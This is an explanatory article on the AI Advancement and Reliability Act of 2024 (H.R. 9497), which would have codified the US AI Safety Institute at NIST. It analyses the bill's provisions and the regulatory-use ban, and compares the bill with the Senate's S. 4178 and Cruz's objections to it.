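# The AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024 (H.R. 9497)

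## What was the AI Safety Institute, and why did some in Congress want it in law?

The *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (H.R. 9497) was a US House bill that would have established in law the AI Safety Institute, the federal government's body for testing advanced AI. The institute had operated since late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, but no statute authorized it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 9 September 2024. The House Science Committee approved it two days later, but the full House never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. The bill would have had the head of NIST establish a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" and did not mention the institute by name. FedScoop reported in *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among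 nine AI bills* that the committee's members understood the center to be the existing institute under a new name.

### NIST

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory for the physical sciences, and took its present name in 1988. It has about 3,400 employees, and five scientists have won Nobel Prizes for work there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). Its staff have set national standards for weights and measures, created a standard for DNA profiling and helped develop weather forecasting. They have worked on speech recognition, an early branch of AI, since the 1990s. Since 2017 they have also tested facial recognition software that developers submit voluntarily, and ranked each product by how accurately it identifies people of different sex, age and race. Brookings, a Washington think tank,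 pointed to this programme in *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) as the model for how a government body could test general-purpose AI.

NIST is a non-regulatory agency. It can publish a standard or a test method, but it cannot license an AI product, order a company to hand over a model or fine a company that ignores its advice. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, lists the laws behind the agency in *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*. They include the statute that sets out its basic functions, one on publishing scientific reference data and one on a clearinghouse for technical information.

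NIST's guidance can become binding on companies if someone with more power adopts it. For example, President Biden's order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), required the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Other agencies then had to take steps towards making those guidelines mandatory, where appropriate.

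### What Biden ordered and what the Commerce Department set up

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1 gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to establish guidelines and best practices for safe and secure AI. The task included writing a companion to the Risk Management Framework on generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) and starting an initiative to create benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST also had to write guidelines for red teaming, which means testing an AI system with structured attacks to find flaws and harmful behaviour.

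Section 4.2 was the compulsory part. It told Commerce to require companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report on their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and their red-team results. The order used the term for large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

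The legal basis for these reports was the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. On the day of the signing, the U.S. Department of Commerce explained in *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities* that another of its agencies, the Bureau of Industry and Security, would use the act. NIST was to write the red-teaming guidance on which the reported tests would be based, but it received no power to demand the reports itself.

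None of these provisions mentions an AI Safety Institute, and neither does the department's account of its new duties. The order created a similarly named body, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, but that was an advisory committee at Homeland Security. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the institute two days after the order, on 1 November 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain for an international summit on AI safety. The department said it would establish the institute through NIST to "support the responsibilities" that the order had assigned to it.

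The order's provisions for NIST assigned tasks, and the Commerce Department chose to create the institute to help carry them out, though Biden may well have asked for one. Press accounts often treat these two steps as one. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, wrote in 2024 that the order had established the institute, and Government Technology's *National AI Safety Institute Consortium Takes Shape* says the order required NIST to establish it. The government's own wording makes the mistake easy to make. The department's November announcement was headlined "At the Direction of President Biden", and NIST used almost the same phrase in May 2024, in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

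A president who revoked the order would therefore end the tasks it assigned but not close the institute, while a Commerce Secretary could close the institute even with the order in force. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The institute remained, though the administration renamed it that June.

### The institute in September 2024

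In February 2024, Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had helped produce the order, as the institute's first director. Kelly described its mission that July in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. She said the institute's purpose was to advance the science of AI safety, which to her meant both assessing and reducing the risks of the most advanced models. Its staff would test new models before release, publish guidance for developers and do their own research. She thought it unusual for one government body to do all three, but defended the combination because so much about the models was still unknown. Even developers, she said, could not always explain why a model produced a given output. She said the institute was "not a regulatory organization" because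 it needed to stay nimble in a field that changed so fast.

Days before the interview, the institute had published draft guidance on preventing the deliberate misuse of advanced models, for example to carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical and biological weapons. The draft set out seven objectives and 21 practices for developers, all voluntary, and the public had 45 days to comment.

The institute had a consortium of outside organisations, which NIST announced on 8 February 2024. It started with more than 200 members, including AI developers, universities, civil society groups, and state and local governments. Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University joined. Members were to contribute to guidelines on red teaming, evaluating what models can do, and watermarking, which embeds a hidden mark in AI-generated content so that others can identify it. By July the consortium had about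 280 members, and Kelly had launched task forces within it on subjects such as biosecurity.

The institute depended on AI companies for access to their models. On 29 August 2024, less than two weeks before Obernolte introduced his bill, NIST announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. NIST called the agreements the first of their kind between the US government and industry. The first published evaluation under the agreements, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, appeared on 19 November, after the House committee had taken up the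 bill.

Congress gave NIST a small budget for the institute, up to $10 million in the fiscal year ending September 2024, while cutting NIST's overall budget by nearly 12%, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. The Senate Commerce Committee wrote in *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* that NIST planned to spend the money on specialists in red teaming and capability testing, a joint research centre and support for the consortium.

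The institute received a second $10 million in July 2024, as a one-time grant from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to the government's own computer systems. The General Services Administration (GSA) announced the grant in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) and justified it on the grounds that federal agencies had no standard process for evaluating AI systems before using them. Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, welcomed the grant but told FedScoop that AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations". She and Obernolte had asked for an extra $10 million in the previous budget round, without success. In January 2025 the institute still had only about 30 employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025).

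### The case for a statute

The president could revoke the order that gave the institute most of its work, and the Commerce Secretary could rename, redirect or close it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argued in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) that "simple department-level action" could alter or end the institute because an administrative change within an agency had created it. In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum that made the institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing of frontier models, but a later president could withdraw the memorandum as easily as the order.

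The risk to the institute became concrete in July 2024, when the Republican Party adopted a platform with the words "We will repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", which MeriTalk quoted in its report on a Senate bill to authorize the institute. The promise did not mention the institute, and NIST had supporters in both parties, but nobody knew what a new administration would do with an office that existed to carry out an order it had repealed. By the end of the year, trade groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of other companies were lobbying Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent, Bloomberg Government reported.

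Obernolte himself argued for continuity. In January 2026, while preparing a new bill on the subject, he said at a hearing that it was "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency", MeriTalk reported. Testing methods take years to build, and companies have less reason to share unreleased models with an office that may be gone after the next election.

With a statute in force, an administration could not have abolished the institute unless Congress repealed or amended the law. H.R. 9497 provided that the head of NIST "shall establish" the Center for purposes set out in the bill, and required that official to report on its budget and goals to a committee in each chamber. An administration would still have had a good deal of discretion, because the bill listed activities that the Center "may" carry out. A later director could have pursued some and neglected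 others.

Money is the larger gap, because Congress normally handles it in two separate laws. An authorization establishes a body or programme and may set how much money Congress can later give it. An appropriation provides the money, usually for one year at a time. H.R. 9497 was an authorization. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, said in December 2024 that it "would authorize the appropriation of $10 million". If the bill had passed, the Center would have received nothing until Congress also passed a spending law, and the bill required the Center to be established only "subject to the availability of appropriations". The $10 million covered only fiscal year 2025, and members argued over whether it was enough.

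Congress can also appropriate money for a body without authorizing it. It did so in the institute's first year, appropriating the first $10 million when no law authorized the institute. Even close followers confuse "appropriated" with "authorized". The Center for AI Policy called that money "authorized" in an article complaining that the institute had no authorization.

### The sponsors and the path to law

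Obernolte introduced the bill with three other members. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was his co-chair on the bipartisan AI task force that Speaker Mike Johnson had launched earlier in 2024. The other two led their parties on the House Science Committee, which had to consider the bill first. Frank Lucas, an Oklahoma Republican, was the chair, and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

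After a bill is introduced, the House refers it to the committee that deals with its subject. The committee may then hold a markup, a meeting to debate, amend and vote on the bill. *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024) provides a transcript of the markup of 11 September, at which members handled nine AI bills in the same way. Lucas called up a bill, the clerk read out its title, members spoke and voted on any amendments, and the committee then voted on whether to send the bill to the full House. A bill that wins this last vote is "ordered reported", but the House need not take it up. If the House does pass it, the Senate must pass the same text, or the two chambers must agree on a common version and both pass it, before the president can sign it. All of this has to happen within a single two-year Congress, and the one in session in September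 2024 had less than four months left.

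## What would the bill have created, and what would it have forbidden?

As introduced in the House by Obernolte and his co-sponsors, H.R. 9497 would mainly have added one new section, 5304, to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal research on AI. It would also have added three definitions to that act, including one of red teaming, and extended a hiring power that NIST already had. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the bill was more "stripped down" than the Senate's and would authorize just a center and a consortium. At markup, the committee added labour organisations and privacy to the text and left the rest unchanged.

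### The Center

The bill required the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, who is also NIST's director, to create the Center. This duty would take effect only once Congress provided money, and the bill set no deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table*, which compares the House bill with the Senate's, criticises this open-ended timing.

The Center had four purposes:

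- to advance the science of measuring how reliable, robust, resilient, secure and safe AI systems are;
- to support NIST's existing laboratories in their own AI work;
- to work with companies, standards bodies, civil society and federal agencies on voluntary best practices and technical standards for evaluating AI;
- to help state, local and tribal governments, universities, companies and the public understand the problems and possible remedies.

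The Under Secretary, or someone the Under Secretary chose, would have run the Center. The bill set no qualifications for the post and did not require Senate confirmation for it. While setting up the Center, the Under Secretary would have had to coordinate with the heads of the National Science Foundation, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, and could have decided whether to consult other agencies.

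### What the Center could do and what it had to do

Paragraph (5) lists the Center's activities. Its opening words are garbled ("The activities of the Center, which the Center may include the following"), but they seem to mean that the Center could choose among them. It could evaluate the capabilities and limitations of AI systems and track them over time. It could also advise federal agencies on managing AI risk, coordinate federal research on the subject, and work with international standards bodies and allied countries.

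The longest item on the list is research on how to measure and test AI, rather than the testing itself. It covers common definitions of safety that would apply across industries, ways to check whether a system withstands unexpected inputs and deliberate attacks, and reference use cases with criteria for judging the safety risk in each. It also includes red teaming as a method to study.

Testing particular models, the work the AI Safety Institute was best known for, was therefore optional. The Future of Life Institute thought the wording on testing was too indirect. It wanted the Center to be able to red-team models itself as well as write standards for others, because it doubted that companies could do all the testing in-house. The bill would not have prevented the Center from red-teaming models as part of an evaluation.

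Paragraph (6) would have given the Under Secretary five duties, arguably none of which required testing a model. The first two were to support research on AI risks "across several timescales", including risks that people could already demonstrate, and to assess scenarios in which AI could threaten economic or national security. The other three were to use outside computing power, data and open-source software where appropriate, build on existing federal investments, and avoid duplicating the work of NIST's laboratories.

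Paragraph (6) also contains a drafting error. It applies these duties to "the activities described in paragraph (6)", but the activities are described in paragraph (5), which is almost certainly what the drafters meant. They may have deleted an earlier paragraph and forgotten to update the cross-reference.

The wrong number appears again in the provisions on the Consortium, which was to support the Center in the activities "specified in subsection (a)(6)". Under a literal reading, the Consortium would have helped with the five duties but not with evaluations, measurement research or international work. Yet one of its goals was to find gaps in the Center's measurement research, which is in paragraph (5). A court would probably have disregarded the mistake, and Congress could have corrected it before a vote.

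### The Consortium, the reports and the internal rules

The bill would also have required the Under Secretary to establish the Consortium, regardless of appropriations, with members from universities, federal laboratories, industry and civil society. Members would have assessed what companies and other interested groups needed and recommended ways to fill gaps in the Center's work, but they could not have directed the Center. The bill did not mention NIST's existing consortium, so it was unclear whether that consortium's members would carry over or have to join again.

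The bill would have required two kinds of report to Congress. The first was annual, starting with fiscal year 2026, and due within 90 days of the president's budget request. It would have summarised the Center's budget for that year and the year before, and described its goals, priorities and measures of success. The second was a single report on what the Consortium's members had contributed, due within two years of the bill becoming law. These deadlines would have put some pressure on NIST to start work, though it could also have reported that the Center did not yet exist.

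The bill would have required the Center, its staff and the Consortium to follow existing federal policies on scientific integrity. NIST would have had to let people, including outsiders such as students, companies and members of the public, report violations confidentially and anonymously. This channel would have covered only breaches of those policies, so an employee worried about a dangerous model at an AI company would have needed another way to report it.

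The security clause applied existing rules on federally funded research, which deal largely with foreign influence and with researchers' disclosure of their funding.

### Money, staff and the sunset

The bill would have authorized $10 million for fiscal year 2025 only, which began three weeks after Obernolte introduced the bill. But Lucas told the committee that it was "$10 million per year", according to the transcript published by Hendrix. Section 5304 would have ended six years after enactment. Congress could still have funded the Center for five of those years, but the bill specified no amount for them.

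A separate hiring provision applied to NIST as a whole. NIST has a special power to recruit people with critical technical expertise outside the normal federal process, and the bill would have extended it from 2027 to 2029, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024). The Future of Life Institute put the limit on these hires at 15 people and pointed out that the power would expire before the Center did, which could leave the Center short of staff in its last years.

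### The four prohibitions and the regulatory-use ban

Subsection (f) lists four things that nobody could read section 5304 as doing:

- giving the Under Secretary any new enforcement power;
- giving regulatory authority to any federal, state, tribal or local agency;
- requiring a private company to share data with the Under Secretary, the Center or the Consortium;
- changing any existing regulatory duty to report information to the government.

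These clauses limit how people may interpret the section. They don't remove any power an agency has under another law, and a later Congress could have made testing compulsory in a separate act.

The regulatory-use ban in subsection (e) goes further. If an entity such as a company shared information with NIST for the Center's or the Consortium's activities, no federal, state, local or tribal agency could use it "to regulate the activity of such entity", even if the agency had full legal power to act against that entity. The bill set no penalty for breaking the ban, so a developer would probably have had to raise the violation in court when challenging an agency's decision.

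If the bill had become law in late 2024, a developer might then have given the Center a new model before release. The testers might have found that the model could guide a non-expert through much of the work of making a biological weapon.

The Center could tell the developer what it found and suggest safeguards. It could also write voluntary guidance for the whole industry, and its duty to assess national security scenarios would give it a reason to study the problem further. If the developer released the model unchanged, the Center could not block the release, fine the developer or demand more data. It might be able to publish the finding, because the House bill, unlike the Senate's, had no confidentiality clause. To keep the finding confidential, the developer would have to rely on its agreement with NIST and on general law, such as the trade-secret exemption in the Freedom of Information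 Act.

The Center could also alert another federal agency to the finding, since the bill let it give agencies "input and support" on AI risk. Some agencies might already know, because, according to NIST (2026), evaluators from across government may take part in tests at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the institute has been called since 2025. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, could warn laboratories and companies that make DNA to order, because a warning is not a regulation. But an agency with power over the developer could not use the finding to restrict the model.

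The fourth prohibition would presumably not have stopped the Bureau of Industry and Security from using red-team results that developers reported to it directly, as far as its own powers allowed. Developers of models above the computing threshold in Biden's order had to report those results to the bureau regardless of what they had given the Center, and the reports would not have gone to NIST for the Center's work.

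State agencies would have faced the same ban, so a state attorney general could not have used the Center's finding to enforce state rules against the developer. But neither a state legislature nor Congress is normally a "department or agency", so either could probably have passed a law about such models in response to a published finding.

### Where the text leaves doubt

The ban would be harder to apply if university researchers tested the model after its release and published the same result. The ban applies to information that someone gave NIST, so an agency that relied only on the researchers' paper could probably act. But if the agency had already seen the Center's finding, the developer could argue that officials knew where to look because of it. The bill had no test for separating the two sources and no rule on which side had the burden of proof.

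Congress had addressed this problem in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which has a similar ban. The U.S. Code limits that ban to information "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency". The word "solely" allows an agency to use facts that it also has from elsewhere, but H.R. 9497 does not include that word.

The ban protected the entity that shared the information, so an agency could apparently have used one developer's information to regulate a competitor. The bill did not settle whether an agency could also use that information to write a rule for all developers, which would regulate the sharer too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 settled this question for shared data on cyber threats. It barred governments from using the data to regulate companies' lawful activities, but under the U.S. Code the data could still "inform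 the development or implementation of regulations" on the security of information systems.

It is also unclear whether the Center's own test results count as information that the developer shared. If they do not, the ban would protect very little in the example, which suggests the drafters meant to include them. If a contractor gave NIST information about a developer, the literal wording would protect the contractor and not the developer. The ban would have ended after six years with the rest of section 5304, and the bill had no clause to keep protecting information that companies had already shared.

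The committee's debate on the bill does little to clarify any of this. Hendrix's transcript shows that no member discussed the ban. Obernolte stressed only that the Center's standards would be voluntary and based on consensus.

### The dispute over the ban

The Future of Life Institute called the ban "highly risky". It argued that the government might learn from the Center's work that a model needed urgent action and then be unable to use that information. It also said the ban could put industry's interests above public safety and was "exceedingly far-reaching" because it applied at every level of government. The objection is strongest when only the Center has found a danger. If the same evidence is available elsewhere, an agency could at least argue that it may act.

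Other groups that wanted tighter rules on AI still supported the bill. The Center for AI Policy wanted compulsory safety tests for the largest models, but its *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024) strongly endorsed the bill. The group expected the center that the bill would create to produce better benchmarks, which would weaken a common objection to mandatory audits. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) also lists Anthropic, Cohere, Google and OpenAI as endorsers, all developers that the ban would have protected.

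The main argument for such a ban is that developers might not volunteer information that a regulator could later use against them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a June 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made this case before Obernolte introduced his bill. It lists fear of leaks and fear of regulatory enforcement among the reasons companies and researchers might keep test results from the government. For example, people who tested a model that could work out classified nuclear secrets might face criminal charges. The report recommends that sharing such results should not expose companies to "regulatory liability".

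They may not need a ban as broad as the bill's. The same report suggests that companies may worry less about giving information to the AI Safety Institute because NIST is not a regulator. It also describes contracts in which an agency promises to use information only for agreed purposes, and it favours compulsory reporting, which the bill did not include.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, also warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that disclosure could increase a developer's legal exposure. They add that a duty to disclose test results may lead some companies to test less rigorously. They propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. But one of their three main goals for reporting is to help policymakers decide what to regulate, and the bill's ban could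 have obstructed that.

In an open letter of June 2024, quoted by Computer Weekly, some employees of AI companies wrote that the companies had "strong financial incentives" to avoid effective oversight, and that the public could not rely on all of them to share risk information voluntarily. If they are right, the least cooperative companies would stay out of a voluntary system even with a promise not to regulate.

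A statutory ban does not appear to be essential for cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI signed their agreements with NIST before the bill existed. H.R. 9497 never became law, yet NIST reported that by May 2026 developers were frequently giving CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. They may have relied on the terms of their agreements or judged that regulation was unlikely, and they might be less willing to cooperate with a government more inclined to regulate. A narrower clause could have addressed that worry by barring enforcement against the company that shared the information while letting agencies use it to write general rules, much as the 2015 cybersecurity law did.

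## What did lawmakers disagree about in the House and the Senate?

Members of both parties wanted to write the AI Safety Institute into law, and committees in both chambers used voice votes to approve bills that would do so. House members disagreed mainly about how much money the institute needed and whether to rename it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, attacked the institute itself as a step towards European-style regulation.

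### The House markup

The two parties had done most of their bargaining before the House Science Committee met on 11 September 2024. According to Hendrix's transcript, Lofgren told members at the start that both sides had worked to agree on every bill and amendment, and she asked them to keep their speeches short.

Obernolte said the United States had to remain the world leader in setting standards for testing AI, and that the Center would help by creating standards and benchmarks for advanced systems. He thought it critical that the standards be voluntary and consensus-based, and that a large group of outside organisations inform the work. His speech on the bill did not mention safety.

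The two sponsors supported the same text for rather different reasons. Lofgren spoke mostly about safety. She said AI had already created hazards on the roads and posed longer-term risks to the economy and national security, while the science of AI safety was "in its infancy". She argued that nobody could govern AI meaningfully without better ways to measure the risks.

The committee adopted two amendments by voice vote, and nobody spoke against either. Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, added labour organisations to the groups that would work with the Center and the Consortium. He pointed out that the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, belonged to the institute's existing consortium, so the change would mainly have protected a role unions already had.

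Stevens's amendment added privacy and confidentiality to the Center's areas of focus. She argued that the government could test models indefinitely and achieve little if the data behind them were not secure. Lofgren's more technical reason was that some generative AI systems leak sensitive data. The amendment concerned research on AI systems and did not promise companies that the Center would keep their information confidential.

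### Was $10 million enough?

Stevens also offered an amendment to delete the $10 million limit. She told the committee that Britain had just put more than $100 million into its institute and that Canada had pledged $50 million after the AI summit in Seoul that May. Congress had given the American institute $10 million for fiscal year 2024. Lofgren added that Britain was putting in ten times what the bill would authorize.

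These comparisons are imprecise because neither member said how many years the foreign sums covered. A British budget of $100 million would be ten times the bill's $10 million only if Britain planned to spend it in one year. Over four years, it would be two and a half times as much per year. Stevens's Canadian figure was probably in Canadian dollars, which would make it about US$37 million. But both countries have far smaller economies than the United States, so they were still committing more relative to their size.

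Lucas thought $10 million was "more than enough" for now. He said it matched Congress's fiscal 2024 appropriation for the institute and was double the $5 million NIST spent that year on all its AI work.

Lucas's two figures are hard to reconcile. If Congress had provided $10 million for the institute alone, NIST could have kept its spending on all AI work to $5 million only by leaving at least half of the institute's money unspent. That is possible, since the institute was new and the fiscal year had not ended. But the $5 million would then reflect how slowly NIST had started spending and would be a poor measure of what the work cost. Lucas may also have been quoting a narrower budget line. He left out a one-time grant of another $10 million that the institute had received in July.

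He also described the one-year authorization as an annual sum, so a member who relied on him would have thought the bill offered several years of support.

Lucas said that deleting the limit would amount to "handing over a blank check". That overstates the amendment's effect, because Congress would still have had to choose a sum in each year's spending law. But deleting the limit would have made it easier to give the Center more money, because House rules generally let a member object to a spending bill that exceeds an authorized amount.

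Stevens withdrew the amendment after discussions with Lucas and Lofgren because she did not want to disrupt the committee's agenda. Lucas said he was happy to keep discussing the amount. The committee's Republican leadership later moved towards Stevens's view. In June 2026, Brian Babin, who succeeded Lucas as chairman, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding for CAISI should perhaps exceed the increases his colleagues were proposing.

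### The name

Lofgren was "disappointed" that the bill dropped the institute's name. She accepted that the change might seem cosmetic, since the mission would stay the same, but thought it could cause confusion at home and abroad. The Future of Life Institute also preferred the old name, because it matched the names of other countries' equivalent bodies and would signal that the United States wanted to work with them.

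Nobody at the markup defended or explained the new name. One likely reason for the change is that many Republicans associated "AI safety" with Biden's order, which their party had promised to repeal. Even supporters of the bill kept using the old name. Casten described his amendment as adding unions to the work of "the AI Safety Institute".

Despite these objections, Lofgren strongly supported the bill and said she would vote for it. The committee approved it by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted. In a statement the House Science Committee published afterwards, Lofgren conceded that not every bill that day was perfect but called the committee "an island of sanity" in Congress.

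### The Senate's version

The Senate already had its own bill, S. 4178, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced it in April 2024 with seven other senators. FedScoop gives its number as S. 4769, which is a different AI bill.

At the committee's markup on 31 July, Cantwell and Young replaced the whole text of the April bill with the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024). It shortened the deadline for setting up the institute from one year to 90 days. It also removed much of the original wording on safety. For example, the institute would develop practices for "reliable and secure" AI instead of "safe" AI. The committee then amended the substitute, and Cantwell formally reported the result in December as U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial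 Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024).

| | H.R. 9497 | S. 4178 as reported (first three rows from the substitute) |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
| **Deadline** | None | 90 days after enactment |
| **Mission** | Advance the measurement of AI reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety; support voluntary standards and public understanding | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI |
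| **Testbeds** | None | Joint programme of NIST and the Energy Department, due within one year |
| **Hiring** | Extends NIST's special hiring power to 2029; limit stays at 15 people | Extends the same power to the end of 2035; limit rises to 30 people |
| **Money** | $10 million for fiscal 2025 | No amount for the institute |
| **Confidentiality** | No clause, but a regulatory-use ban | Limits access to information that a company considers confidential and exempts it from public disclosure |
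| **Sunset** | New section ends after six years | None for the institute; testbeds end after seven years |

The House bill dropped "safety" from the body's name but kept it in the mission, while the Senate bill kept it in the name but dropped it from the mission. Democratic staff on the House committee told FedScoop that the biggest differences between the bills concerned the mission's focus on AI safety and misuse. They said the House drafters had benefited from the institute's own vision document, which came out in May 2024, a month after the senators introduced their bill. The staff expected members of the two chambers to negotiate the remaining differences "in conference".

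The committee's Republican spokesperson said House drafters had left out the Senate bill's additions, such as testbeds, prize competitions and international cooperation, because they "fall under NIST core activities". This explains only some of the differences. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, not NIST, would have chosen the prize priorities, and the House bill did include international cooperation as one of the activities the Center could carry out.

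The Senate bill's testbeds would also have gone well beyond NIST's usual work. A testbed is a facility or system for running tests that others can repeat. NIST and the Energy Department would have built the programme together, with access to the national laboratories and, if necessary, to classified facilities. They would have had to give priority to security weaknesses, including models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own and threats from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Companies could have volunteered their models for testing. H.R. 9497 would have let the Center decide whether to evaluate models.

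The Future of Life Institute preferred the Senate's approach to testbeds, though it worried that few companies would volunteer. It also thought the Senate bill was better on the deadline, hiring, and tools to detect AI-generated content and protect models from attack. It favoured the House bill for its broader mission, its help for federal agencies in managing AI risks, and its annual reports on the whole Center. It also preferred the House bill on China because it left room for cautious contact. The Senate committee had adopted an amendment by Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, that kept China out of the bill's international alliances until China met its trade commitments.

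The limits of 15 and 30 people applied only to NIST's special hiring power, and the agency could also hire people in the ordinary way. The April version of the Senate bill made this explicit by allowing the special appointments "in addition to" regular staff. The group misread the limits as caps on each body's total staff, and called even 30 "extremely restrictive". The Senate's terms were still more generous than the House's.

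The group's view of the confidentiality clause is more persuasive. The Senate bill would have let each company decide which of its information was confidential, and only the company and the institute could have seen that information. The institute could have released combined data without identifying details. The group thought this was appropriate for a voluntary scheme, but wanted an exception that would let the institute share information with the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security when national security required it. The Senate clause restricted access more tightly than the House's regulatory-use ban, which limited how other agencies could use a company's information but did not stop them from seeing it.

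### Cruz's objections

Cruz filed dozens of amendments before the Senate markup, including one to replace all of S. 4178, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). He made his case in an opening statement, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*.

Cruz argued that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerated the dangers of their products, and that their companies placed former employees in the government to write rules for AI. In his account, the companies then praised the resulting bureaucracy because it protected them from smaller competitors. He called this "regulatory capture", where an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to oversee it. He said the existential dangers were "all theoretical" and warned that heavy regulation would help China overtake the United States. He preferred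 narrow laws against specific harms, such as his own bill on fake explicit images of real people.

During the debate, which Forbes recorded, Cruz said S. 4178 would establish a "radical AI safety institute" controlled by White House political staff and people from large technology companies. He predicted that it would turn NIST's voluntary risk framework into the standard for regulating AI. Because NIST's guidance on generative AI listed environmental impacts among the risks, he expected the government to demand environmental assessments from AI developers. One of his amendments would have prohibited such requirements, another would have rescinded Biden's executive order, and a third would have stopped the administration from making international AI agreements without Congress's approval.

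The amendments on environmental assessments and the executive order each failed by 14 votes to 12. Every Republican who voted supported both, including S. 4178 sponsors Young, Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. These three sponsors evidently wanted to keep the institute but get rid of the order that had given it most of its work. Axios' *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024) described Cruz's amendments as a sign that the approaching election would make committee work more partisan.

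Cantwell answered that the bill placed no new requirements on companies. She argued the United States led in innovation largely because the government had worked with industry on standards, as it had for the internet. She also cited a letter from more than 40 companies and organisations, including the consumer group Public Knowledge and the data company Palantir. She said nothing else before the committee dealt with the executive order. She rejected the idea that AI's dangers were only theoretical and gave the example of companies using people's personal information to charge them more.

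Other sponsors presented the bill as a way to help industry. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, Blackburn said the bill would require the government to identify regulatory barriers to AI innovation. Young said that voluntary standards would support innovation while accounting for risks.

The bill's text supports Cantwell on the institute's powers, because it gave the institute no new enforcement authority and companies could have ignored its standards. Cruz's concern about what might happen later was still reasonable, since other agencies can make NIST's guidance binding, as Biden's order had shown. But those agencies could have done so even without an institute, so voting down the bill would not have removed the risk.

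His charge of regulatory capture is harder to assess. Large AI companies did support the institute, and its director had come from the White House. But the companies could have had other reasons to support it, such as wanting common tests that customers would trust. Voluntary standards also do little to keep out competitors unless governments or large customers require them.

Cruz did win two changes, one of which addressed his complaint about industry staff in government. Before doing AI work under the bill, contractors, consultants and others who work for an agency without being federal employees would have had to certify that they would not perform tasks reserved for the government. Inspectors general would have audited the arrangement every year. The Future of Life Institute feared this would discourage outside experts the testbeds would need.

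His other successful amendment would have required the president to prohibit federal agencies from promoting any of 13 ideas in their AI policies. MeriTalk mentioned two of them, that one race or sex is inherently superior and that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. The reported text also covers the ideas that developers should design AI to prevent "disparate impacts" (unequal effects on groups such as races or sexes) and that they should assess those effects before release. The amendment might therefore have stopped NIST from recommending tests for bias, which were already part of its work. The Future of Life Institute called it problematic and thought it could limit valuable research, including the institute's own.

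### Other Senate proposals

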